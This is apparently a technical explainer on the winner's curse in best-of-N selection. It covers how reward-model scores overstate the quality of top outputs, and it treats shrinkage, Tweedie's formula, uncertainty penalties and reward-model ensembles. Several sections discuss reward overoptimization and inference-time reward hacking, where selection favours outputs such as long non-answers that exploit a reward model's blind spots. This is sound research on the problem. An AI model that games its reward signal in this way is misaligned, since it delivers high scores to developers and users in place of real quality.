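# Shrinking or discarding the highest reward-model scores in best-of-N selection

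## What goes wrong when the highest-scoring output is chosen?

A large language model writes its answer with some randomness at each step, so one prompt can yield a hundred different answers of varying quality. Software can check a program or a sum, but it can't check the answers to most prompts, such as requests to summarise a letter or explain a diagnosis, and paying a person to read all hundred would cost too much. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to grade the answers. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the score, which is meant to predict the output's true quality. The outputs with the highest scores pose a problem because their scores are the most likely to be too high.

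Reward models usually learn from comparisons. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, people look at two outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer takes a language model, attaches a small final layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the model until preferred outputs tend to get the higher number. The recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a judge prefers output i to output j is

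P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions as they were, so a score has no natural zero, and since each comparison concerns a single prompt, nothing in the formula ties the scores for one prompt to the scores for another.

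### Best-of-N and rejection sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N outputs for a prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Raising N uses more computation in the hope of getting a better answer. Lambert says the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

Rejection sampling begins in the same way, but the developer then fine-tunes the language model on the high-scoring outputs. The developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 outputs for each of many prompts, then keeps either the highest-scoring output for each prompt or the highest-scoring outputs across all prompts. These two rules can select quite different outputs. In Lambert's small example with five prompts, the second rule takes two outputs from one prompt and none from another.

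The term "rejection sampling" has three meanings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use it as another name for best-of-N, while here it means selection for training. In statistics, where the term comes from, it is an algorithm for drawing from a distribution f that is hard to sample directly. The algorithm takes draws x from an easier distribution g and accepts each with probability f(x) / (M·g(x)), where the constant M is large enough to keep that ratio at or below 1. The accepted draws then follow f exactly. Each draw is accepted or rejected independently of the others, so taking more draws gives more samples from the same f. With a reward model and a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring output, each output competes against the others for its prompt, and problems start because taking more outputs makes the selection more extreme.

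### The winner's curse

In best-of-N, an output can rank first because it is good or because the reward model scored it too high, and usually both contribute. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) applies an old observation about auctions to this problem. When every bidder has to estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated most, and the winner overpays.

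The effect occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the alternative a decision-maker picks is, on average, worth less than its estimate. In their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three alternatives are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is entirely error.

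With reward models the outputs do differ in quality, so part of a high score reflects real quality. Suppose that true quality R and the scoring error vary across outputs as independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that the score S is their sum. Variances add, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws is about 1.77. Hu and Tang (2026) use this figure in a similar calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The highest of 16 scores therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

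How much of the 2.50 is quality? True quality and error contribute equally to the variance of S, so on average they contribute equally to any given score: an output with score s has expected true quality s/2. The winner's true quality therefore averages 1.25, and the other 1.25 is luck. In general, if a share h² of the variance in scores comes from true quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the winner's score overstates its quality by

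(1 − h²) · σ · κ

on average. A more accurate reward model shrinks this quickly. Halve the standard deviation of the error, and the winner of 16 scores about 1.97 with a true quality of about 1.58. A perfect reward model would find an output worth 1.77.

Sampling more outputs raises the winner's score and its true quality, though slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical result that the expected maximum of N standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 ln N) and comes close to it when N is very large. Going from 16 outputs to 1,000 raises the expected maximum only from 1.77 to 3.24. In the example with equal variances, the winner's score therefore rises from 2.50 to 4.58 and its true quality from 1.25 to 2.29. The overstatement also rises from 1.25 to 2.29.

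Overstatements of this kind can be large. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. The selection step is the same as in best-of-N, but the loops use no learned reward model, and the error comes from the small number of items. When the loop reused the same 16 items to choose between rewrites, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

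A reward model's errors are harder to remove than sampling noise. Adding test items averages out sampling noise, but scoring the same output again with an ordinary reward model gives the same number. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how far systematic error can mislead in another field, the assignment of refugees to cities. In a simulation where no assignment policy could beat a random one, the usual method, in which a predictive model both helps to choose the policy and estimates its benefit, still reported employment gains of around 60%. The paper also proves that fitting separate models on separate halves of the data, one to choose and one to evaluate, does not reliably remove the false gain, because both models can err in the same direction.

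### When overstatement does harm

None of this yet shows that picking the highest score is a mistake. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example, in which every score equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is then wrong by the same amount, but however large that amount is, best-of-N always returns the best output.

The normal example is less extreme but leads to the same conclusion. Expected true quality is s/2, which rises with s, so the output with the highest score also has the highest expected quality, and drawing more candidates still helps. If the highest score is 2.50, that output has an expected quality of only 1.25 and roughly a 4% chance of being worse than the average output, but it is still the best choice.

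Overoptimization is the harmful case: the score of the chosen output keeps rising with the budget while its true quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where the decline sets in the hacking threshold. (Overfitting is a different failure. As Lambert explains it, an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas in overoptimization the score really does go up on new outputs, and the score was the wrong thing to raise.)

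Gao and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a short argument. If true quality and error are independent and normal, expected true quality rises linearly with the score, whatever the two variances. They call the effect of this kind of noise regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It can make selection less effective, but it can't make expected true quality fall as the score rises. In their experiments true quality did fall, so either the errors were not independent and normal or something other than noise was involved. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches regions where the reward model had no training examples and the patterns it learned no longer hold. They illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may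 keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### Two answers to an extreme score

One can respond to a suspiciously high score by shrinking it or discarding the output. Shrinkage assumes the score is too high and replaces it with an estimate of true quality closer to a prior mean, which is roughly the quality one would have expected before seeing the score. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data. Discarding removes the highest-scoring outputs and chooses among the rest, on the assumption that a score this high is a sign that something has gone wrong.

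How much halving the scores or discarding the top output reduces the overstatement is a poor measure of whether it helps the user. In the normal example with 16 outputs, halving every score lowers the winner's average from 2.50 to 1.25, which is exactly right as a forecast, but the user receives the same output as before. Discarding the top output also reduces the overstatement, because the runner-up's lower score contains less luck, but the user then receives a worse output on average.

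A fair comparison of selection methods has to use the true quality of the outputs they choose. The reward model cannot measure this, so researchers have to check answers with software, ask human judges, or use a stronger reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues did in their experiments.

### The calibration curve

Whether best-of-N helps or harms depends on how true quality varies with the rank of the score, and one curve captures this. Give each output a quantile u between 0 and 1, the fraction of outputs for the same prompt that score below it. An output at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of what the model would write for that prompt. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at quantile u. If V(N) stands for the expected true quality of the winner at budget N, then

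V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

The derivation is short. Assume that the N outputs are independent draws and that no two scores tie.

1. Any of the N outputs may win, and all have the same chance. V(N) is therefore N times the expected value of a quantity that equals the first output's true quality if that output wins and zero if it does not.
2. Suppose the first output lies at quantile u. It wins if the other N − 1 outputs all lie below u. Each does so with probability u, by the definition of a quantile, and they are independent, so the first output wins with probability u^(N−1).
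3. Outputs at quantile u have average true quality Q(u), and the quantile of a random output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging Q(u) · u^(N−1) over that range and multiplying by N gives the integral.

At N = 1, the formula gives the average of Q, which is correct for a single random output. In the normal example, Q(u) is the standard normal quantile function divided by √2, and the integral at N = 16 is again 1.25.

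The proof relies mainly on Khalaf and colleagues' result that the winner's quantile follows a Beta(N, 1) distribution, with density N·u^(N−1). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) state the identity in terms of the calibration curve in *Whether or Where?* and prove it much as above, crediting Khalaf and colleagues for the framework. The identity also holds for averages over many prompts, with Q averaged in the same way.

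One consequence is that only the ranks of the scores matter. Doubling the scores, taking their logarithms (if they are positive), or shrinking them all towards the mean with one increasing function leaves each output's quantile unchanged, and V(N) with it. The size of the winner's lead doesn't matter either. If the runner-up scores 3, the same output is chosen whether it scores 9 or 3.1.

The identity also links overoptimization to the shape of the curve. Adding an output to the pool never lowers the winner's quantile, so if Q never falls as u increases, V(N) cannot fall as N grows. A larger N can therefore lower V(N) only if higher-scoring outputs are worse on average over some range of u.

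The part of the curve that matters depends on the budget N. The winner comes from the top fraction δ of the ranks unless all N outputs fall below it, so the probability is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For any sizeable N, this is about 63% when δ = 1/N and about 95% when δ = 3/N. So, roughly, V(N) depends on the top 1/N of the curve and the ranks just below. At N = 64, the top 1% of ranks supplies 47% of the winners, which Gui and colleagues round to half.

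In a hypothetical example, true quality equals the quantile, Q(u) = u, except in the top 1%, where the reward model has a blind spot and true quality is zero. The integral then gives V(N) = N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1), compared with N/(N+1) without the blind spot.

| Budget N | Winners from the top 1% | V(N) without the blind spot | V(N) with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
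| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

True quality peaks at 0.81 for budgets of 9 and 10, then declines. By N = 64 the search is barely better than taking one output at random, and by N = 256 it is far worse. A test of the reward model on ordinary pairs of outputs would hardly detect the fault, because the blind spot lowers the average quality of all outputs by only 0.01 and the score orders outputs perfectly for 99% of the ranks. Trying best-of-N at N = 4 would not give much warning either. Gui and colleagues prove in general that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their values of V(N) differ by at most N·δ times the full range of true quality. For a fault in the top 0.1%, that is at most 0.4% of the range at N = 4, but at N = 1,000 the bound allows a difference as large as the whole range.

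## When does shrinking scores change the choice?

Best-of-N picks the output with the highest score, so shrinkage changes the choice only if it puts a different output first. This depends mainly on whether the reward model is equally reliable for every candidate. If it is, and its errors are not too extreme, shrinkage corrects the scores without changing their order. If it is much less reliable for some candidates than for others, shrinkage can change the order and give the user a much better output.

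### The posterior mean

In the earlier normal example, now with general variances, true quality R across the outputs for one prompt is normal with mean m and variance τ². The score S is R plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance v. The distribution of R is the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with an observed score s to give the posterior, the distribution of quality among outputs with that score. The posterior mean, E[R | s], is the natural shrunken score.

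To find it, multiply the prior density at r by the density of the error that would turn r into s. The product is proportional to

exp(−(r − m)²/2τ²) · exp(−(s − r)²/2v).

The exponent is quadratic in r, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean sits at its peak, where (r − m)/τ² = (s − r)/v. Solving for r gives

E[R | s] = m + h²(s − m), with h² = τ²/(τ² + v).

The shrinkage factor h² is the same share of score variance as before, which is 1/2 when the variances are equal. The posterior variance is h²v.

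Quality need not be normal. If the error is normal with known variance v, then for any prior

E[R | s] = s + v · f′(s)/f(s),

where f is the density of the scores and f′ its slope. Gu and Koenker (2023), in *Invidious Comparisons*, trace this formula to a 1956 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins, who credited it to M. C. K. Tweedie. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, named it after Tweedie and studied it as a correction for the largest of many estimates. The proof takes two lines. The density f(s) is the average, over the prior, of the normal error density at s − r. Differentiating that error density with respect to s multiplies it by −(s − r)/v, so f′(s) = −(s − E[R | s]) · f(s)/v, and rearranging gives the formula. In the upper tail the density is falling, so f′ is negative and the correction pulls the score down.

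The prior no longer appears, only the density of the scores. We can estimate that density from the scores themselves, so this is an empirical Bayes method. Geneticists use it on the apparent effects of many thousands of gene variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the procedure, which sorts the standardised effects into bins of equal width, estimates the log density from the bins and calculates its slope.

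Shrinkage can be nonlinear when the prior is far from normal. Suppose every output is either good (R = 1) or bad (R = −1), with even odds, and the error variance is 1. The posterior mean is then tanh(s), the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent. A score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.46, a score of 2 to 0.96, and a score of 4 to 0.999. Raising the score from 2 to 4 barely increases the posterior mean, but the output that scored 4 still ranks higher.

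### Smith and Winkler's remedy

Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of adjustment to correct for the optimizer's curse and called it "disciplined skepticism". *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their method, which is to put a prior on the true values, model how accurate the estimates are, apply Bayes' rule, and rank the alternatives by posterior mean instead of raw estimate.

The recipe works because it conditions on the estimates, which the chooser can see. A posterior mean is right on average over the possible true values given those estimates, whereas an unbiased estimate is right on average over the possible errors given a true value the chooser doesn't know. The estimates determine which output any rule chooses, so the expected quality of that output is its posterior mean. If the prior and the error model are right, the winner's posterior mean therefore doesn't overstate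 its quality on average, even though the chooser picked the largest of many.

The same reasoning shows that no rule based on the same information can beat choosing the output with the highest posterior mean. The expected quality of any output a rule picks is that output's posterior mean, which can't exceed the highest one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof along these lines. It adds that choosing by posterior mean beats choosing by raw estimate only when the two rules pick different alternatives, which is the condition that matters for best-of-N.

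An estimate can overstate the value of the chosen alternative even when that alternative is the best one. In a correction to their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and gave each estimate an error with standard deviation 1. With a spacing of 1, the best alternative has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate overstates the true value by 0.54 on average. With a spacing of 2, those figures are 92% and 0.21. (The 2006 paper gave the overstatements as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.) Shrinkage can remove the overstatement, but it can raise the 73% only if it changes the order of the estimates.

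### Why equal error leaves the order alone

Suppose all candidates have the same prior, of any shape, and independent normal errors with the same variance v. Then the posterior mean always rises with the score. We can prove this by calculating the slope of the posterior mean as a function of the score.

1. Write E[R | s] as a ratio of two integrals over r. The lower integral adds up prior density times error density, and the upper one adds up the same product times r.
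2. Differentiating the error density with respect to s multiplies it by (r − s)/v. By the quotient rule, the slope of the ratio is E[R(R − s)/v | s] − E[R | s] · E[(R − s)/v | s].
3. The terms containing s cancel, which leaves (E[R² | s] − E[R | s]²)/v. The numerator is the posterior variance.

So

d/ds E[R | s] = Var(R | s)/v.

A variance can't be negative, and with normal error it is zero only if all outputs have the same quality, in which case the choice doesn't matter. The output with the highest score therefore has the highest posterior mean, so shrinkage picks the same output as best-of-N. In the normal case the formula gives a slope of h²v/v = h², as expected.

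The identity is an old result of Hatsel and Nolte. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (Dytso et al., 2021) gives a simple proof and extends it, showing that each further derivative of the posterior mean is proportional to the next cumulant of the posterior. The third cumulant measures skewness, so the curve can bend up or down depending on which way the posterior is skewed, but it never slopes downwards. Gao and colleagues' argument, in which expected quality follows a straight line, is the special case where quality is also normally distributed.

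A similar conclusion holds without a prior. As Gu and Koenker recount, Raghu Raj Bahadur showed in 1950 that when several normal populations have a common variance, the best impartial rule is to choose only the one with the largest sample mean. Rules that first test whether the means differ, and spread the choice over several populations if the test finds no difference, do worse.

A prior with heavier tails greatly changes how much scores shrink, but not their order. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting the measured effects of winning product experiments at Meta. It lets each experiment's prior variance grow with its observed effect, so that very large effects hardly shrink. With a baseline prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 2 into 1 and an estimate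 of 10 into 5, while their formula gives 1.11 and 9.62. Both formulas give higher values for higher estimates when error variances are equal, so they pick the same winner.

The slope of Tweedie's formula is 1 + v · (log f)″, where (log f)″ is the curvature of the log density. This slope is never negative for the true density, but it can be for an estimated one, especially at the top, where there are few scores to estimate the density from. If the fitted curve ranks a lower score above a higher one, either the density estimate is poor or the assumption of equal normal error is wrong, but you can't tell which from the formula alone.

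### Errors that are not normal

The result also holds for any error that is independent of quality and has a log-concave density, meaning the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Normal, logistic, Laplace and uniform errors qualify.

Let p be the error density and compare a score s with a higher score s′. Moving from s to s′ multiplies the posterior density at each quality r by a weight

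w(r) = p(s′ − r)/p(s − r),

apart from a constant. Because log p is concave, its slope at s − r is at least as great as its slope at s′ − r, and the difference between those slopes is the rate at which log w(r) changes with r. So w never falls as r rises, and the higher score shifts weight towards better outputs. The change in the mean is

E[R | s′] − E[R | s] = Cov(R, w(R) | s) / E[w(R) | s],

and the covariance can't be negative, since R and w(R) move in the same direction.

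The posterior mean may stay constant as the score rises, however. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error has a Laplace density, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. For any score above 1, the likelihood of quality r is proportional to e^(r/b), where b sets the spread of the error, and the score cancels out. Scores of 5 and 50 then have the same posterior mean, so shrinkage creates a tie between them but no reason to prefer the 5.

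Shrinking can change the choice if either condition fails. A Student-t error isn't log-concave, because its log density curves upwards in the tails, and with such errors the posterior mean can fall as the score rises. Independence fails when the error depends on the output, as when a reward model overrates long answers.

### What shrinkage is still good for

When shrinking leaves the order unchanged, the most direct reason to do it is to report the winner's score honestly. The raw score leads people to expect more than they will get, whereas the posterior mean is a fair estimate.

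Such an estimate usually needs no second correction for having been selected. According to Mudd and colleagues, the posterior already accounts for selection if the true values and the estimates are drawn together, as when many different product changes each get one test. It does not if a single change goes through many tests and the analyst keeps only the successful ones. Best-of-N normally resembles the first case, since each output is a fresh draw with its own quality. Scoring one output ten times with a noisy judge and reporting only the best score would resemble the second.

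Shrinkage also matters when the alternative to the winner is outside the pool. In the example with 16 outputs and equal variances, suppose a service can pass a prompt to a human expert, whose answer is worth 1.0 after costs on the same scale. If the service compared the raw winning score with 1.0, it would use the model's answer 99% of the time. But expected quality is only half the score, so the model's answer is worth using only if its score exceeds 2.0. The correct rule sends 27% of prompts to the expert, although best-of-N picks the same candidate under both rules.

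Shrinking scores can also change comparisons across prompts, because scores are more reliable for some prompts than for others. Suppose one prompt's winner scores 2.5 above that prompt's average and has a shrinkage factor of 0.5, while another's scores 4 above its average and has a factor of 0.2. The expected improvements are 1.25 and 0.8, so the winner with the smaller lead has the larger expected improvement. This matters for rejection sampling when a developer keeps the highest scores across all prompts instead of the best output for each. Shrinkage estimates only how much each winner improves on its own prompt's average. Comparing absolute quality across prompts requires more information, because the scores have no common zero.

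### Unequal error can reverse the order

Now let the error variance differ between candidates, and suppose one knows it. A reward model might be fairly sure about a short factual answer and much less sure about a long answer in an unusual format. With a standard normal prior, consider two outputs:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Error variance | 3 | 0.5 |
| Shrinkage factor | 0.25 | 0.67 |
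| Posterior mean | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Posterior variance | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Best-of-N selects A, but B has the higher posterior mean. Given these scores, B has about a 75% chance of being the better output. A would need a score of 5.87 to match B's posterior mean.

Shrinking scores can have a large effect on the choice from a whole pool. Suppose that the true qualities of 16 outputs come from the same standard normal prior, but eight outputs have noisy scores with an error variance of 3, while the other eight have scores with an error variance of 0.5. Choosing the highest raw score picks a noisy output 78% of the time, although the noisy outputs are no better on average, and the winner's average true quality is 0.97. Choosing the highest posterior mean picks a noisy output only 22% of the time and raises average quality to 1.23. Discarding the eight noisy outputs without looking at their scores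 and choosing the highest remaining score gives 1.16, which is most of the gain.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the same point with a small game. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and range from 36 to 60. The box labeled 60 looks best, but it holds five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box.

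When errors differ, the prior mean also affects the choice. With equal errors, a higher prior mean raises every posterior mean by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. With unequal errors, it raises the noisier output's posterior mean more, because that estimate depends more on the prior. In the example of A and B, A becomes the better choice if the prior mean is above 1.72. A team that shrinks towards a badly chosen mean can therefore make worse choices when errors are unequal.

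Different priors can reverse the order of two candidates even if the errors in their scores are equal. Suppose the candidates come from two language models, one whose outputs average 0 and one whose outputs average 1. If shrinkage moves each score halfway toward its model's average, a score of 2.0 from the weaker model becomes 1.0 and a score of 1.5 from the stronger model becomes 1.25. In ordinary best-of-N, all the candidates come from one model and one prompt, so they share the same prior unless the developer adjusts it using other facts about each output, such as its length.

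### One score cannot reveal its own reliability

All of this assumes that the error variance is known, but for reward models it usually isn't. If each output is scored once, the scores in the normal model have variance τ² + v, and their distribution doesn't show how much of that is quality and how much is error. For example, a score variance of 2 fits a quality variance of 1.8 and an error variance of 0.2 just as well as a quality variance of 0.2 and an error variance of 1.8. The shrinkage factor is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so a winning score 2.50 above average could mean an expected quality 2.25 or 0.25 above average. Scoring more outputs once each would give a better estimate of the total variance but wouldn't help separate quality from error.

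Other applications of empirical Bayes have a separate source for the error variance. To compare schools, Walters (2024) explains in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, analysts usually estimate each school's effect on test scores and use the variation among its pupils to compute a standard error. They subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimated effects to get the variance of the true effects, which they use with the standard errors to calculate the shrinkage factors. A reward model's single score provides no such variation from which to compute a standard error. Tweedie's formula also requires the error variance, v. Geneticists can use the formula because standardising their estimates fixes v at 1.

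Repeated scores help if their errors are independent. Two scores of the same output, R + e₁ and R + e₂, then have covariance τ², which separates quality from error. But a reward model's errors mostly persist when it scores the same output again. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, splits a judge's error into lasting preferences, which judges may share, and noise that is fresh each time. Averaging reduces only the error that judges don't share, so a panel's scores can look much steadier than a single judge's and be almost as biased. If 12 judges' biases are correlated at 0.9, the panel reduces bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while its noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's.

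Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the judges' shared error has a variance of 0.8, and the fresh noise in each score has a variance of 0.2. Two scores of the same output will correlate at 0.9, and an analyst who treats all their agreement as quality will set the shrinkage factor to 0.9 when it should be 0.5. The analyst will then estimate the quality of the winner, which scored 2.50, as 2.25 instead of 1.25. In the extreme case, the analyst scores each output twice with the same deterministic reward model, gets identical scores, and concludes that no shrinkage is needed.

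A developer can estimate how much to shrink scores more directly by having people or software measure the true quality of a random sample of outputs, then regressing true quality on score. The slope is Cov(R, S)/Var(S), which equals h² when the error is independent of quality. Using one slope for every output only rescales the scores. To change the choice, a developer needs to estimate how reliability varies between outputs, for instance by fitting separate slopes for different kinds of answer or by estimating each output's uncertainty another way.

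### Intervals for the winner and rankings of the whole pool

Other statistical methods correct the winner's estimate without a prior. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, construct confidence intervals that, unlike ordinary 95% intervals, remain valid even when the winner was chosen using the same data.

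Zrnic and Fithian start with a region wide enough to cover all the candidates' true values at once, then concentrate the allowance for error on the candidates close enough to have won. With 16 independent standard normal errors, the winner's interval extends at most about 2.95 either side of its score. If the winner is far ahead, the interval narrows towards the usual 1.96, because selection did little to inflate the score. The method works even if the errors depend on each other in unknown ways, but it needs a known bound on their likely size, which, as before, a single reward-model score does not provide.

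With these intervals, the winner is still the output with the highest raw score, and the correction only describes how good it may be. The intervals are an alternative to shrinkage for reporting or abstaining, and their guarantee doesn't depend on a prior. Among the methods that Zrnic and Fithian review, only the randomised ones change the choice. These add noise before choosing or hold back part of the data, which makes tighter intervals possible, but the choice is usually worse because they pick a "noisy winner".

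Gu and Koenker study how to select the top fraction of a large group. They treat ranking as a compound decision, meaning many similar decisions judged by their combined result, and use all the scores to estimate the prior. They compare several selection criteria, including the posterior mean and the probability that a candidate truly belongs to the top fraction. They prove that these criteria all give the same ranking as the raw scores when error variances are equal. With unequal variances, the rankings can differ from the raw-score ranking and from each other.

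Outputs A and B illustrate the disagreement. B has the higher posterior mean, but A's quality is more uncertain, so A is more likely to exceed any threshold above about 2.9, though both chances are under 1%. A user who wants a good answer should take B, but someone searching for a rare breakthrough who can easily discard failures might prefer A. The choice of criterion can greatly change how many of the best candidates are found. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, 5% of candidates were far better than the rest and the noise was very uneven. With the same limit on false selections, ranking by the probability of being above zero found 39% of the best candidates, while ranking by the probability of being in the top 5% found 69%.

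Better ranking can't recover information that the scores lack. Gu and Koenker calculate that when quality and error vary equally, about 53% of those selected as the top 10% don't belong there, even if the selector knows the prior and the error distribution exactly. If quality varies five times as much as error, the figure falls to about 30%.

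## Do scores corrected for uncertainty pick better outputs in practice?

Shrinkage can change the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others, so a practical method must estimate how uncertain each score is. Researchers have estimated this by training several reward models, putting a probability distribution on a reward model's weights, or measuring how unusual an output looks. They usually subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty and pick the output with the highest resulting score. In most published tests this raises the true quality of the chosen output, but it is less clear why.

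### Shrinkage and caution

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty. Starting from the posterior mean, it is

E[R | s] − k · √Var(R | s),

where k sets the degree of caution. At k = 0 this is the posterior mean, and choosing the highest one gives the best expected quality if the prior and the error model are right. A larger k gives up some average quality to make a bad result less likely. Output B from the earlier example has a posterior mean of 1.47 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.58. Suppose a third output, C, has a mean of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20. With k = 1 the bounds are 0.89 and 1.10, so the cautious rule takes C. That costs 0.17 in expected quality and cuts the chance of a result below 0.8 from 12% to under 1%.

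Someone answering medical questions might accept that trade. But the studies of best-of-N mostly report average quality, and on that measure caution beyond the posterior mean can only cost something. Why, then, do penalties raise the average? One likely reason is that researchers subtract them from the raw score, which nobody has shrunk. In the normal model the posterior mean equals the raw score minus

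v(s − m)/(τ² + v),

and for scores above the prior mean m, this deduction also grows with the error variance v. A penalty on the raw score can therefore act as a rough substitute for shrinkage. Outputs A and B had raw scores of 3.0 and 2.2 and error standard deviations of 1.73 and 0.71. Subtracting k standard deviations puts B first whenever k exceeds 0.78, which is also the choice that maximises expected quality.

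A penalty for uncertainty is a crude substitute for shrinkage. Shrinkage moves an uncertain score toward the prior mean and never past it, so a score below the mean goes up. A penalty lowers every uncertain score and can push it any distance below the mean.

### Ensembles of reward models

The first systematic test measured uncertainty by how much reward models disagreed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They then ranked outputs by the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus half the variance.

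Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train the small reward models (44 million parameters each in the main test) and graded the selected outputs. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped. They sampled up to 12,500 outputs per prompt.

At the largest budget, 12,500 outputs, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates an output can still raise the average. The percentages overstate the ensembles' advantage somewhat if the single models had already passed their peak by that budget, since a developer could have sampled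 fewer outputs. The plain mean also beat single models, so part of the gain came from averaging, which makes the score more accurate.

Reward models' scores have no common zero, which can cause problems when they are combined. If one of the five models scores every output for a prompt much lower than the others do, the lowest score always comes from that model, and the ensemble ranks the outputs exactly as that model would alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

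### Errors that the members share

Write the score from member i as

Sᵢ = R + B + Eᵢ,

where B is an error that all the members make on this output and Eᵢ is the member's own. As with a panel of judges, averaging reduces only the Eᵢ. The spread between members also reflects only the Eᵢ, so a penalty based on disagreement ignores B completely.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and the reward models' shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5. The winner of 16 outputs has an average quality of 1.25 when chosen by one reward model, 1.40 by the mean of five and 1.44 by the mean of infinitely many. With an error-free score, it would be 1.77. The mean of infinitely many models would still overstate its winner's quality by 0.72 on average, but there would be no uncertainty in that mean left to penalise.

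In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study the ideal model that maximises expected score while staying close to the original language model. They prove that if reward models' errors are unbiased and independent, optimising their average score approaches the result of optimising true quality as more reward models are added.

To measure how much reward models have in common, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summarising Reddit posts, the medium-sized models averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But in best-of-16, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half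 the time. Reward models that shared pretraining with the one picking the winners also scored those winners higher than the others did. Fine-tuning the same base model five times, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore gives a less varied ensemble than five separate pretraining runs.

*Helping or Herding?* used ensembles of five reward models and tested best-of-N with up to 32 outputs for a dialogue task and 64 for summaries. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, and the separately pretrained kind did best, but neither removed the problem. In one example, every member gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimised language models against the ensembles, summaries became too short if the aim was factual accuracy and too wordy if the aim was general quality.

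These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, and the source of the labels may explain much of the difference. Coste and colleagues used the same reward model to label the data and to define true quality, so the labels were correct except where they were randomly flipped. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for dialogue and for general summary quality. If annotators tend to favour longer answers, every ensemble member trained on their comparisons can learn to favour them too.

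### Bayesian reward models

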